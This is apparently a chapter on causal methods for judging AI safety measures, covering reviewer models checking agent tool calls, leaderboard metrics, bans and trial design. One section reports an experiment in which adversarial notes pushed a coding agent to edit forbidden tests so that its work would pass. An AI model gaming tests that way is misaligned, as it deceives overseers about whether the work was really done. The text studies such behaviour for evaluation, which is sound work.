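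2. For each decision, take the run's final outcome and correct for later reviews that differ from the continuation policy. If the policy is "no more reviews" and the run had one more, subtract the blip effect of that review.
3. Subtract the blip effect of the current review as well. If the formula is right, the expected remainder no longer depends on the current coin flip.
4. Choose β so that this holds in the data. For every feature, the sum of (A − e(h)) × f(h) × remainder over all decisions has to be zero.

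The later corrections depend on coefficients that are also unknown. If each phase of the task has its own coefficients, the analyst can start with the last phase and work backwards. If phases share coefficients, the analyst solves all the equations together. Sawarni and colleagues also subtract predictions based on the history, which reduces noise. Wrong predictions don't bias the result, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the history.

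To get a policy's value, they apply the correction to every decision in the run, including the first:

V(π) = E_g[Y + sum over decisions of (π(h) − A) × b(h; π)]

where π(h) is 1 if the policy calls for a review and 0 if it doesn't. A decision that already agrees with the policy needs no correction. This formula replaces the coin with the policy one decision at a time from the end, as the earlier sum of −0.14 and −0.06 did for filtering. They fit a separate formula for each policy and subtract the value of never reviewing.

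Agreement between the formula's answer for the first estimand and the weighted estimate does not show that the formula is right. The two are almost identical in these experiments, but Sawarni and colleagues explain that this is expected when the review probability is constant, even if the formula is wrong. The chatbot formula that assumed one effect for every account would also have passed this check because it got the week-2 average right, but its estimate for week 1 was off by a quarter.

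### Customer support

Sawarni and colleagues' first test uses τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an online shop. They made a variant of each of 114 tasks and ran every original and variant ten times, for 2,280 randomized runs per agent. One agent used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, and the other Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. It could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer, but it couldn't look anything up in the shop's database.

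When later reviews were still assigned at random, review helped GPT-5 nano both when it read data and when it changed data. The intervals for cancelling orders and changing items were above zero, but the interval for changing payments included zero. For Claude Haiku, the average effect across all calls that read data was close to zero, but reviewing calls for a customer's account details had a positive effect, which a company looking only at the broad category would have missed.

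They then checked g-estimation by running the GPT-5 nano agent 456 more times under each of nine policies, such as "review every order-details call and nothing else". Both g-estimation and the direct runs gave an estimated positive gain over never reviewing for all nine policies. Their 95% intervals overlapped every time, and the direct estimate fell inside the g-estimation interval for eight of the nine.

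This check is useful evidence because it tests the estimates that depend most on the formula, but it is fairly coarse. If about half of the runs succeed, the difference in success rate between two sets of 456 runs has a 95% interval of about 6.5 percentage points either way, so the check could miss an error of several points. The nine gains are also all measured against the same estimate for never reviewing. If chance made that estimate too low, all nine policies would look better than they are.

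Testing nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, not counting the baseline, and a tenth would need another 456. The 2,280 randomized runs, however, can be used to evaluate any policy whose blip effects the formula describes well, without further runs.

### Phone tasks

The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, simulates a phone. The agent sends messages, edits contacts and sets reminders, and it can earn partial credit. Sawarni and colleagues ran 129 scenarios in eight versions each, three times per version, for 3,096 runs per agent. If the agent proposed several calls at once, one coin flip applied to the whole batch.

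The researchers estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Both estimates assume that a coin flip decides whether each later call is reviewed.

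The second result is weaker evidence for reviewing timestamps than it appears, because the intervals are pointwise: each has a 95% chance of containing its own true value. Across 49 groups, we would expect two or three intervals to exclude zero even if review never had any effect. A simple correction for 49 comparisons would widen the timestamp interval to about −2.6 to 16.4, which includes zero. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat such results as candidates for a separate trial with the comparison fixed in advance. They also chose the structure of the ToolSandbox formula after looking at diagnostics for rare tools, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

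### Pressure to break the rules

In the third experiment, the intervention is an attack, a note that encourages the agent to break the rules. ImpossibleBench gives the agent programming problems, some with contradictory tests, and the rules forbid editing the tests. The agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts and could also stop and report that the tests were inconsistent. After each of the first five failed attempts, a coin flip determined whether it received this note or a neutral one. The outcome was whether the run ended in a detected violation. Sawarni and colleagues analysed 1,218 runs after excluding 18 with no recorded outcome.

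| When the agent received the adversarial note | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than 50% of tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80% but not all tests passed | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

They conclude that the agent is easier to steer when it has few attempts left or is close to finishing. The evidence is stronger for being close to finishing. If the estimates are treated as independent, the interval is roughly 1 to 9 points for the gap between 5.7 and 0.3, and roughly −1 to 13 points for the gap between 9.4 and 3.3.

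The first and fifth attempts also differ in what can happen afterward. The note after the fifth failure is the last one, so its effect is the same under every continuation policy. After the first failure, an agent that received a neutral note may still receive adversarial ones later, which can shrink the difference between the two groups. Runs that reach a fifth failure also probably involve harder problems, because they had no earlier success, report or violation. The larger figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the same agent on the same problem becomes three times as easy to steer.

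In this experiment, the blip effect and the policy gain can differ greatly for the group of decisions where the agent has already received an adversarial note. Another note at that point could have a large effect, but a policy that sends notes only to agents that have already received one never sends the first, so its gain is exactly zero.

### How far the agent results extend

Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested fairly small models on benchmarks that the strongest models may already have mastered. The size of the review effects probably also depends on how much stronger the reviewer was than the small agent. A company whose agent already runs on its best model has no stronger reviewer available except people.

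The features are another weak point, because Sawarni and colleagues chose them by hand for each benchmark. In the shop, the formula includes whether the agent proposes to change data after the customer has confirmed. The software counts a confirmation if any earlier message contains "yes", "confirm", "proceed" or "go ahead", so "I can't confirm that" would count. Such an error doesn't bias the weighted estimate for the first estimand, but it can bias the estimates for the other two. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose better features and that researchers could test them on held-out runs. They note that success on the randomized-continuation effect would not show that the formula is right for other continuations.

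### Randomizing once per session

Arena's Agent Arena leaderboard uses randomization to answer a different question. People bring their own tasks, such as writing code or researching a topic, and software randomly chooses the agent's components for each session. The version Arena introduced in June 2026 ranked only the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. The choice stays the same for the whole session, so there is no later assignment to specify. The estimate covers everything that follows from the choice, including how users react.

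Arena compares each option with a fixed baseline distribution, a stochastic policy that usually gives every option the same probability. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are included. In a simplified example, three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions, and each model's score is its distance from the average. The scores are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model joins with a success rate of 70%, the average rises to 55% and the first model's score falls to +5, although its success rate hasn't changed. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions so that the leaderboard reflects current agents.

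The leaderboard can help a company choose a model, but it can't show which of the model's tool calls need review, because nothing is randomized within a session. Sawarni and colleagues' design is better suited to identifying those calls than to choosing a model, since each experiment keeps the agent fixed and varies the reviews.

Even when the model is randomized, a comparison restricted to sessions where something went wrong can be biased, because the model affects which sessions those are. Arena's original "Bash Recovery" signal had this problem. It measured how quickly an agent recovered after a command-line error, so it excluded sessions without errors. Suppose model A makes errors in 10 of 100 sessions and recovers in 5 of them, while model B makes errors in 50 of 100 and recovers in 40. Model B has the higher recovery rate, 80% against 50%, but it leaves 10 users stuck, while model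 A leaves 5.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 October 2026 it replaced this signal with "Bash Reliability", which counts failures per call and credits sessions without failures. On 30 September it had made a similar change to "Steerability", which originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

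On 18 November 2026, Arena announced another methodology update, with revised signal definitions and a new Agent Arena Index. A model's score from June and its score from after these changes therefore measure partly different outcomes, so they could differ because of the new definitions alone. For the September and October changes, Arena said it would publish past scores recalculated under the new definitions, which would make it possible to compare scores from before and after those changes.

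## Systems, users and attackers that change during the study

Arena's scores changed partly because Arena changed how it calculated them. The system, its users and its attackers often change too. A provider that has chosen a continuation policy still has to specify which version of the system its comparison covers, over what period, and whether it is counting incidents per account or across the whole service. Analysts who make these choices differently can get different answers even if they agree on everything else.

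### Past effects and forecasts

Suppose a safeguard prevents 4 incidents per 1,000 sessions in its first quarter but only 1 per 1,000 in its second, because attackers have learned to get around it. If both quarters have the same number of sessions, the average effect is −2.5 incidents per 1,000 sessions. This correctly summarizes the half-year but describes neither quarter. The average also depends on traffic. If the second quarter had three times as many sessions as the first, the average would be −1.75, even though the effect within each quarter would be unchanged.

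A manager could have any of three targets in mind when asking what the safeguard does:

| Target | Answer | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Effect over the observed period | −2.5 | Reporting what the safeguard achieved |
| Effect of continuing with the current version | −1 if attackers stop adapting, about −0.25 if the effect shrinks by three quarters again | Keeping or dropping the safeguard |
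| Effect of a future version | −4 if an update surprises attackers as much as the original did, less if they have learned general tricks | Paying for an update |

The last two are forecasts. Even with a perfect experiment during the first two quarters, estimating them requires an assumption about how attackers, users and the system will change. Assuming that the trend across the two quarters continues in a straight line is a poor choice here, because it implies that the safeguard will cause 2 extra incidents per 1,000 sessions next quarter.

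The provider should also check whether attackers adapted. Suppose that without the safeguard the service would have had 5 incidents per 1,000 sessions in the first quarter but only 1.25 in the second, because a group of attackers lost interest. In that case, the safeguard prevented 80% of incidents in both quarters, and it could be just as useful as before if the group returned. If the service would instead have had 5 in both quarters, the share prevented fell from 80% to 20%. The right decision depends on which explanation is correct, and the provider could find out by leaving the safeguard off in a small random group of sessions each quarter.

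### People who join late

Change over time causes a less obvious problem when accounts enter a study on different dates, as new accounts usually do. Suppose half of the accounts join at the start of quarter 1 and half at the start of quarter 2. The provider wants to know what share of accounts have an incident within two quarters of joining. Among early accounts, 10% have a first incident in their first quarter of use, and 10% of the rest have one in their second. Attackers are more skilled by quarter 2, so 20% of late accounts have an incident in their first quarter of use. The study ends after quarter 2, so the provider does not observe the late accounts' second quarter of use.

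The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the risk at each stage among the accounts still under observation, then multiplies the shares of accounts that get through each stage. The risk is 15% in the first quarter of use and 10% in the second, where only early accounts remain, so the estimate is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%. If late accounts face another 20% risk in their second quarter, the correct figure is 27.5%.

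Gasparollo and Stensrud (2026), in *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time*, show why the usual fix, adjusting for entry date, fails. When entry date is related to risk, early accounts can't stand in for late ones, so leaving out entry date violates exchangeability. Adjusting for it means comparing accounts that joined at the same time, but no late account has a second quarter of follow-up, so the adjustment violates positivity.

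Any answer then needs what Gasparollo and Stensrud call an extrapolation assumption, and the assumption depends on the method:

- **Survival curves**, including weighted ones, require that at every length of follow-up, the people who entered early enough to be observed have the same risk as everyone in the target population. In the example, late accounts would need a 10% risk in their second quarter.
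- **Models of the hazard** require that the fitted formula stays correct after the study ends. A formula that gives late accounts twice the risk of early ones at every stage produces the 27.5%.

If risk depends on entry date, a hazard model that omits the date will generally be wrong, however flexible it is. Including the date helps only if the model's formula also holds in the unobserved period. Gasparollo and Stensrud stress that even if a study finds no link between entry date and outcome, one could appear afterwards.

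Analysts often make this leap, and Gasparollo and Stensrud give an example. A 2019 study of statins and cancer enrolled people from 1999 to 2015, followed them until 2016 and reported survival over ten years. Someone who entered in 2015 would not reach ten years until 2025. They think this was probably harmless in that study, but part of its result was still a forecast about the years after publication.

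### How wrong a forecast would have to be

Instead of defending an extrapolation assumption, an analyst can ask how badly it would have to fail before the effect disappeared. Gasparollo and Stensrud split each policy's total risk into the part from events during the study and the part that the model projects afterwards. They then look for the number c that solves

R1(during) + c × R1(after) = R0(during) + R0(after)/c

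where R1 is the risk under the policy that looks better and R0 the risk under the other. They call c and 1/c the c-values.

Suppose the provider estimates that 8% of filtered accounts have an incident within a year of joining (6 points observed and 2 projected), compared with 12% of unfiltered accounts (9 observed and 3 projected). Solving 6 + 2c = 9 + 3/c gives a c of about 2.2. The filter's apparent benefit would therefore vanish if the later risk were 2.2 times as high as projected for filtered accounts and less than half as high as projected for unfiltered ones. The provider can then judge whether attackers could plausibly adapt that much.

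Gasparollo and Stensrud's first case study imitates a well-known analysis from 2000 of zidovudine, an early HIV drug. They simulated men who entered a study on different dates and had up to 16 visits, six months apart. The table below gives the estimated shares of treated men still alive after six and a half years. The second column comes from versions of the simulation that followed everyone to the end.

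| Simulated situation | Everyone followed | Kaplan–Meier | Hazard model without entry date | Hazard model with entry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later entrants have lower risk | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| The same, but zidovudine works better after the study ends | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| As in the second row, but most men enter early | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The estimates in the first two rows are the same, but the right answers differ. The two situations differ only after the study ends, so no analysis of the study's data could distinguish them. In the third row, about 95% of the men entered in the first six of the 16 periods, and few had much missing follow-up. The problem nearly disappears for the population as a whole but remains for the men who entered late.

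In the third situation, zidovudine's survival benefit over the full eight years would vanish only if the projected risk after the study were 3.4 times too low for treated men and 3.3 times too high for untreated ones. With less than six and a half years of follow-up, too few deaths occur after the study for any such error to cancel the benefit. Gasparollo and Stensrud constructed these data to include a benefit, so the results can't confirm that the drug worked. Their historical argument is more persuasive. Towards the end of the original study, doctors were moving from zidovudine alone to combinations with other drugs, which a later trial found more effective. The original analysis therefore probably understated the benefit of treatment in the following years.

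The second case study uses real patients. A 2025 paper in *Nature* had reported that Covid mRNA vaccines helped cancer patients who were taking immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Gasparollo and Stensrud reanalysed the patients with non-small-cell lung cancer as a target trial, with 277 in each arm. Patients entered between December 2020 and September 2022, and follow-up ended in August 2024, so the last to enter had only 23 months of follow-up, although the curves run to nearly four years.

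Estimated survival was 62% with vaccination and 54% without it at two years, and 48% and 40% at the end. The 95% intervals overlapped throughout. The projected risk after the study would have to be wrong in each arm by a factor of about 22 to cancel the apparent benefit at 27 months, 3.6 at 35 months, and 1.8 at 44 months. Gasparollo and Stensrud suggest using such figures to decide where to stop reporting, and two of their rules would end the curves at 32 or 35 months.

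The c-values don't show which way the later risks are likely to differ. If the vaccine changes the immune system slowly, the projections understate its benefit. If vaccinated patients live long enough to receive more toxic treatments, the projections overstate it. The c-values also don't account for sampling error, and the sample is too small to show that the vaccine helped at all, even with a factor as large as 22.

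An AI provider can deal with missing follow-up more easily than most cancer researchers can, because incidents usually happen sooner than deaths. It can limit its claim to the length of use that its newest accounts could have reached, or wait a few months for the missing data. But attackers may have changed by then, so applying the finding about last spring's accounts to the next ones would again be a forecast.

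### Several interventions under one name

In the original zidovudine analysis, "on zidovudine" covered both men who took the drug alone and men who took it with other drugs. Silent updates create the same ambiguity in AI systems. The provider logs "filter on" for eight weeks, but in week 5 it replaces the underlying model, or a supplier does so without announcing it.

Suppose the filter prevents 5 incidents per 1,000 sessions with the old model but only 1 with the new model, which refuses most dangerous requests by itself. The filter's average effect over the study is −3 incidents per 1,000 sessions if the provider updates the model after week 4, and −4 if it does so after week 6. A provider that used the −3 to forecast the harm from removing the filter would overestimate it threefold, because only the new model is still running.

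The average is the effect of using the filter along with the updates that happened, on their actual dates. It is a legitimate estimand for a report on the past, but nobody can adopt it as a policy because the old model is gone. To make a decision, the provider would need either the effect with a named version of the model or the effect under a rule such as "always run the supplier's latest model". The second effect is again a forecast, because the rule covers models that don't exist yet.

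Randomization helps if the provider records the model version. When an update reaches filtered and unfiltered accounts at the same time, the comparison within each period is still fair, and the provider can report the two effects, −5 and −1, separately. If the update reaches only the filtered accounts, the experiment measures the combined effect of the filter and the new model, and no adjustment can separate them. Updates made in response to a bad week are worse, because they become part of the sequence of decisions and create the same time-varying confounding as the staff's week-2 filtering.

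Outside researchers often have no version log. They could send the same test prompts every day and watch for a sudden change in the answers. This would catch some updates but miss any that affected only other kinds of request.

### Predicting the effect of the next version

Running a new trial for every update is expensive. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out what an old trial can show about a version it did not include. They have medical software in mind, such as a system that alerts doctors to possible sepsis, but a system that alerts human reviewers to risky conversations has the same structure.

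Suppose a trial compared no alerts with alerts for every conversation that scored above 0.80. A new version that uses the same scores but alerts only above 0.90 is fairly easy to evaluate, because evaluators can estimate its outcomes from the no-alert group for conversations scoring up to 0.90 and from the alert group for those scoring higher. A version that alerts above 0.70 is harder to evaluate, because no reviewer in the trial received an alert about a conversation scoring between 0.70 and 0.80. If 10% of conversations fall in that range and the outcome is whether an incident occurs, the bounds on the new version's incident rate are at least 10 percentage points apart.

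Reviewers' trust complicates even the easier case, because people who see many false alarms start to ignore alerts. The same alert can therefore have a different effect when it comes from a better version. Chen and Oberst assume that, for any given output, a version with better measured performance never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume that when the system raises no alert, people behave as they would without it. A trial with at least two versions can expose failures of both assumptions, because the analyst can compare outcomes in cases where the versions gave the same output. This is one reason they recommend trying several versions at once.

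Their simulation shows what the bounds can do. There are four equally common types of patient, and the trial includes no alerts, a model that alerts for the second type, and a model that alerts for the third and fourth. Nobody in the trial gets an alert for the first type, who are the sickest and whom doctors already watch closely. Two new models are under consideration. The following figures follow from the published settings, ignoring sampling error:

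| New model | Accuracy in predicting disease | Bounds on survival from the trial | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for types 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | At least 70% | 71% |
| Alerts for types 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 36% to 62.5% | 48% |

The more accurate model saves fewer patients because many of its alerts give doctors information they already have, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would pick the wrong model. The bounds for the two models don't overlap, so the trial can identify the better one even though it tested neither.

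This approach accounts for changes in the model but not in the people around it. Chen and Oberst assume that patients and their responses to a given output stay the same between the trial and the new version's launch. That is fairly reasonable for sepsis, but an attacker may study the alert system, and after a few weeks an alert that used to stop an attack may only delay it. A provider could still use the bounds for an update to a tool that its own staff use, but it would need fresh data for attackers.

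### Models that change the evidence about themselves

A deployed model can alter the data that the provider uses to judge it, even when the model and its users stay the same. Machine-learning researchers call this performativity. With the chatbot's risk signal, for example, 40% of high-signal accounts would have an incident without filtering, but the records show only 24% when staff filter as they originally did and 20% when they filter every such account. The signal seems to get worse as staff act on it more often, although it picks out the same accounts as before.

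*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The doctor sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment after five days. The model predicts each patient's risk both with and without the appointment.

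Splitting the records by what doctors did is not enough to fix the bias. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients as likely to return if they get no appointment. Without one, half of them have a 70% risk of returning and half have a 50% risk, so the model would be right for 60% if nobody got an appointment. Doctors book appointments for 90% of the first half and 50% of the second. That leaves 50 patients from the first half without an appointment, of whom 35 return, and 250 from the second, of whom 125 return. Among these 300 patients, the model is right for 160, or 53%. Weighting by the doctors' decisions, as in the first section, counts each of the 50 patients ten times and each of the 250 twice, which gives 600 returns out of 1,000, or 60%.

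Feng and colleagues then ask what the hospital should monitor, and offer three criteria:

1. The model's average predictive values stay above set thresholds. These are the share of high-risk predictions followed by a readmission and the share of low-risk predictions followed by none.
2. The same values stay above thresholds within each of several named groups of patients.
3. For no kind of patient is the predicted risk more extreme than the true risk by more than a set tolerance.

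The third criterion is the strictest, since a model can meet the first two while being badly overconfident about a small group. Hospitals can check each of the three criteria with data either from patients whose appointments they randomize or from ordinary care, which makes six procedures. All six keep a running total of the model's errors and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit.

| Criterion | With randomized appointments | With ordinary care |
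|---|---|---|
| Average values | Needs known probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 | Needs positivity, exchangeability and an initial period to learn how doctors decide |
| Values within groups | Same, plus a choice of groups and thresholds | Same, plus a choice of groups and thresholds |
| Overconfidence | Needs no positivity | Needs exchangeability but neither positivity nor an initial period |

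The more accurate a model is, the harder positivity is to satisfy, because doctors are more likely to follow the model every time.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues made the model's predictions worse after the 500th patient. They varied how much worse the predictions became, for which patients, and whether the change affected outcomes with or without an appointment, which gave 12 settings. They set the limits so that each procedure would have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

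Among the six procedures, the two that checked for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Their lead was generally larger when the change was small or affected few patients. Which of the other two criteria did better depended on whether the problem was widespread or confined to one of the named groups. The overconfidence checks did best even though Feng and colleagues favored the other two criteria, by setting the limits in a way that made those criteria more sensitive than they would normally be and by ignoring errors in estimating how doctors decide.

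Randomizing appointments made less difference than one might expect. It sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, who were less common in ordinary care, and slowed it down when the change affected patients without them. For overconfidence, randomized and ordinary-care data performed about equally well. The seventh procedure, a naive one that ignored the doctors' reactions, was erratic. It was among the slowest in some settings but the fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the observed success rate had already dropped when the hospital launched the model.

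Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check with ordinary data a reasonable choice for this case, but its alarms are harder to interpret. An alarm may mean that the model has deteriorated or that it was always wrong about some small group. None of the six procedures measures whether the model helps patients. Feng and colleagues note that this is a different estimand and would need a different kind of randomization. Similarly, a chatbot provider could learn that its risk signal is still accurate without knowing whether acting on it prevents anything.

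Later work has added tools without settling which quantity to monitor. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists hold-out sets, which keep some people outside the model's influence, and tests for whether a model caused a shift in its own data. A hold-out is simple, but if the provider left 100 high-signal accounts unfiltered to check the signal, it could expect about 20 more incidents than if it had filtered them.

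*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes that, before training a model, researchers assign predictions to cases at random and compare outcomes to test whether predictions influence what they predict. One difficulty is that people may react differently to predictions they have learned to trust, and Chen and Oberst point out that raising alerts at random would undermine that trust. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory for calculating confidence intervals when decisions based on predictions change the target.

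### Banned accounts and returning owners

Bans often violate the assumption of no interference, because people can open new accounts.

Suppose 100 abusive accounts would cause 10 incidents each, or 1,000 in total. The provider bans 50 of them at random, and 30 of the banned owners return on new accounts and cause 10 incidents each. Comparing the banned accounts, which cause no incidents, with the other 50, which still cause 10 each, gives an effect of −10 incidents per ban. But the service still has 500 incidents from the accounts that weren't banned and 300 from the new ones, so the total falls from 1,000 to 800, or −4 per ban.

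These are two estimands:

- The **account-level effect** is the change in an account's own incidents if the provider bans it, with its treatment of other accounts unchanged.
- The **service-level effect** is the change in all incidents on the service if the provider follows one banning policy rather than another, here divided by the number of bans.

The account-level effect shows whether enforcement works, for example whether a banned account can still send requests through an old access key. The provider needs the service-level effect to decide whether to keep banning people, or how many staff to assign to it. A dashboard that reports −10 would make bans look two and a half times as effective as they are.

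Randomizing more accounts doesn't help, because the 30 new accounts belong to neither group in the experiment. The provider could link new accounts to the owners of earlier ones, perhaps through payment details, and count incidents per person. It could also randomize larger units that share few attackers, as medical trials do with whole hospitals, or it could turn the policy on and off over time. Each option works only to the extent that its units are separate. Similarly, the communities related to r/The_Donald made poor comparisons because they shared members with it.

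Interference can also make the comparison between accounts understate part of a ban's effect. Suppose owners who are not banned become more cautious and cause 8 incidents each instead of 10. The gap between banned and unbanned accounts shrinks to 8, but the service now has 400 incidents from the old accounts and 300 from the new ones. The service-level effect is −6 per ban, larger than before, even though bans seem less effective in the experiment.

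Measuring the effect on a single service is itself a choice of unit. In the original example, 20 owners didn't come back. If 15 of them moved to a rival chatbot and caused 10 incidents each there, the effect across both services would be −1 per ban. The provider may reasonably care about the effect on its own service, which is −4 per ban, but a regulator would probably care more about the combined effect.

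A service-level effect also depends on how many accounts are banned. If widespread bans create a market for ready-made accounts, the thousandth ban may prevent fewer incidents than the tenth. A provider that tested its policy on a few accounts would then overestimate what a full launch could achieve.

The gap between the two estimands gives the provider an upper limit on what stricter checks on new accounts could add. In the original example, each ban stops 10 incidents on the account but only 4 on the service, because people who return cause the other 6. Keeping all 30 of those people out would prevent another 300 incidents, more than the 200 that the bans prevented by themselves. This limit doesn't account for the legitimate users that stricter checks would turn away.

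## Writing the specification for an AI safety programme

A provider that bans accounts must also decide what to try first and when to restore access. Suppose the chatbot provider now runs its measures as one programme. An account with a high risk signal gets strict filtering. If the signal turns high again, a person reviews the account's conversations. If the reviewer finds serious misuse, the provider suspends the account and restores normal access after a clean period.

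That description is too vague to evaluate. A suspended account can't misuse anything, for example, so every suspended account automatically has a clean period. The provider has to decide whether "clean" means two weeks without misuse during the suspension or four weeks of ordinary behaviour after the suspension ends, because these are different policies.

### The protocol

Before anyone looks at outcomes, the provider could write down the following target trial:

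| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligible accounts | Accounts at least 30 days old whose signal turns high for the first time between 1 March and 31 May. Accounts with the same owner count as one. |
| Policy: filter only | Strict filtering starts with the next message and ends after four low-signal weeks in a row. |
| Policy: filter and review | The same, but if the signal is high in a later week, a reviewer reads the flagged conversations within 24 hours and warns the owner after confirmed serious misuse. |
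| Policy: full programme | The same as filter and review, but the provider suspends the account for two weeks instead of sending a warning. The account then returns under strict filtering. |
| Start of follow-up | The moment the signal first turns high |
| Assignment | Software picks one of the three policies at random for each owner at that moment. |
| Harm | Confirmed serious harms per 1,000 owners, including harms from new accounts that the same owners open |
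| Cost | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked per 1,000 owners, and days of suspension for owners who had not misused the service |
| Length of follow-up | Twelve weeks for every owner |
| Contrast | Full programme minus filter and review, and filter and review minus filter only, by assigned policy |
| Model updates | Updates reach all three groups on the same day. Software logs the model version for every session. |
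| Departures | Owners who leave stay in the count. The provider reports how many leave under each policy. |
| Suspensions | Part of the full programme, but a deviation under the other two policies |
| Emergencies | Under every policy, staff act at once if they see an immediate danger to someone's life. |

Follow-up starts at assignment because the three groups are still comparable then. If the provider counted from the day of suspension, it would leave out the misuse that led to the suspension, and the other two groups would have no matching start date. The provider won't have complete data until 23 August, when the last owners to join finish follow-up.

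The protocol counts harms per owner because the policies change how many sessions there are. Suppose 1,000 owners under filter and review have 50,000 sessions and cause 50 harms, while 1,000 owners under the full programme have 30,000 sessions and cause 36. Harms per session are 20% higher under the full programme, but harms per owner are 28% lower. Counting wrongly blocked requests raises a similar problem. Suspended people make no requests, so suspending innocent people would lower the count. The provider therefore has to count their lost days separately.

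### Two decisions and two designs

The provider can choose a design and an estimator once it knows which decision the study is for. Suppose it is deciding whether to launch suspensions across the whole service. Like bans, suspensions can change what happens on other accounts, so the provider needs the service-level effect. It should randomize groups that rarely share users, such as countries, instead of individual owners as in the table. It can then calculate the harms per 1,000 owners in each country and compare the averages. Twenty countries give it 20 data points, however many accounts they contain. If the same reviewers will run the programme after launch, the provider should estimate the effect of assignment.

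Now suppose the provider wants to know whether it could lift the filter after two clean weeks instead of four. Only accounts that reach two clean weeks matter for this decision, and lifting one account's filter probably has little effect on other accounts. Software can therefore randomize each account when it reaches two clean weeks and start a new twelve-week follow-up, while the rest of the programme continues as before. Reviewers may keep a filter on longer than the rule allows because of something they read. If software will lift all filters in future, the provider needs the per-protocol effect. It can estimate this by weighting, as in the semaglutide example, but only if reviewers record their reasons.

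### Finding more harm by looking harder

Human review may prevent harm, but it also finds harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose owners cause 100 serious harms under filter only, and the automated monitor finds 30 of them. Under filter and review, they cause 60, and the monitor and reviewers together find 48. The provider logs 60% more incidents, although harm fell by 40%.

The provider therefore has to measure harm separately from enforcement, and in the same way under every policy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of how AI access affects people, recommends recording harms with the same instruments in both groups and using graders who don't know which group an output came from. For the chatbot, one classifier could flag sessions under all three policies, and graders who play no part in enforcement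 could read the flagged sessions. The provider would first have to remove warnings and reviewers' notes, since these would reveal the policy.

Rare harms make this difficult. Suppose one million sessions contain 100 harms, and the classifier flags 10,000 sessions that include 80 of them. Graders read all the flagged sessions and one in 50 of the rest, which is another 19,800. They still have a 67% chance of finding none of the 20 harms the classifier missed. The comparison then has to assume that the classifier misses the same share of harms under every policy, which could be false if people under strict filtering learn to phrase their requests less obviously.

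Graders can't ignore an immediate danger, so the emergency rule has to apply to them too. They can wait until follow-up ends to grade less urgent sessions. If they graded those sessions earlier, their findings might lead staff to step in more often, which would change the policies the study is comparing.

### The sample needed for a rare harm

If the harm rate is p1 under one policy and p2 under another, each group needs roughly

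n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

sessions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power).

| Harm rate under the weaker policy | Reduction under the stronger policy | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Half | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | A fifth | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 47,000 |

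Even with 470,000 sessions per group, the provider would expect only about 47 harms in one group and 24 in the other. For novel causal claims, the trial guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5%, which would raise the number of sessions needed per group to about 800,000. The guidelines allow researchers to relax this level for very large preregistered studies.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but one determined person can cause several harms. If each owner has 20 sessions and the correlation between sessions from the same owner is 0.05, the sample must be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large. The provider would then need about 920,000 sessions per group, from 46,000 owners.

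Enrolling only accounts with a high signal reduces the number of sessions the provider needs, because harm is more common among them. If it is ten times as common, the provider needs a tenth of the sessions, though the result then applies only to such accounts. The provider could also count milder incidents, which are more frequent. But a filter that stops careless misuse may do little against the people who cause serious harm, so a fall in mild incidents is weak evidence that serious ones have fallen too.

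### When withholding protection would be wrong

In the example with 470,000 sessions per group, the group with the weaker policy would have about 24 more harms than the other. That may be acceptable if the harms are spam messages. The provider shouldn't run the trial if the harms are suicide attempts and it already has good reason to think the stronger policy works.

The provider can still learn a lot without leaving anyone unprotected. In the protocol above, every owner gets at least strict filtering, and the study randomizes only the additional measures. Nobody knows in advance that suspension is better than a warning, since a suspended person may open a new account that staff don't watch. If the provider has too few reviewers for everyone, it can draw lots to decide who gets reviewed first. This is fair and gives the provider a randomized comparison until everyone has been reviewed, but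 it can't use that comparison to measure effects that take longer to appear.

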